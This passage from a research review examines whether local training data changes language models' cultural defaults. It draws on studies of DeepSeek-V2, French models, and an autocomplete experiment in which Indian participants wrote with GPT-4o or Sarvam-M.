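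Other evidence is more favorable to local training. *Cultural (In)Competence* (2026) cites two studies in which training on text in a culture's main language made answers fit that culture better. It also notes that DeepSeek's developers removed material reflecting specifically American views from DeepSeek-V2's training data, and that the model then did worse on tests of alignment with American values. The choice of training text can evidently weaken a default, although removing American material does not by itself add knowledge of other places.

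The evidence that local training helps French models is mixed. A small comparison in *MSQA* (2026) suggests that it improves knowledge of French culture, but the models also differed in design and data. In *CARTE* (2026), French models had no consistent advantage over global models of the same size on regional vocabulary. Models of all kinds did better on the Paris region than on the rest of France, so a national model can still default to one region.

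*Computational Orientalism* (2026) proposes that a developer's country affects a model's default assumptions only when the training data is largely separate from the Western web. This would fit the results from India and an earlier finding that the Chinese chatbot ERNIE Bot reflected Chinese norms. If the proposal is right, a model trained mainly on Western text and then tuned on a small local collection will mostly keep its Western default.

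Agarwal and colleagues tested the default more directly by having 115 Indians write short texts about their favorite food, festival and public figure, and an email to their boss. Some received suggestions from GPT-4o or Sarvam-M as they typed. Of Sarvam-M's first suggestions for food and public figures, 92% were non-Indian, such as pizza or Oprah Winfrey. For festivals it usually suggested Diwali, while GPT-4o suggested Christmas. Sarvam-M's local training had changed the default for festivals but not for food or public figures.

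When the system prompt said that the user was Indian, all of Sarvam-M's first suggestions were Indian, but its descriptions remained generic, with phrases such as "spices that tell a story". Texts written with GPT-4o scored 0.559 for similarity to essays that Indians had written without AI, compared with 0.575 for Sarvam-M and 0.578 for Sarvam-M with the added context. Stating the country corrected the choice of food or celebrity but barely made the writing more like what Indians wrote on their own.
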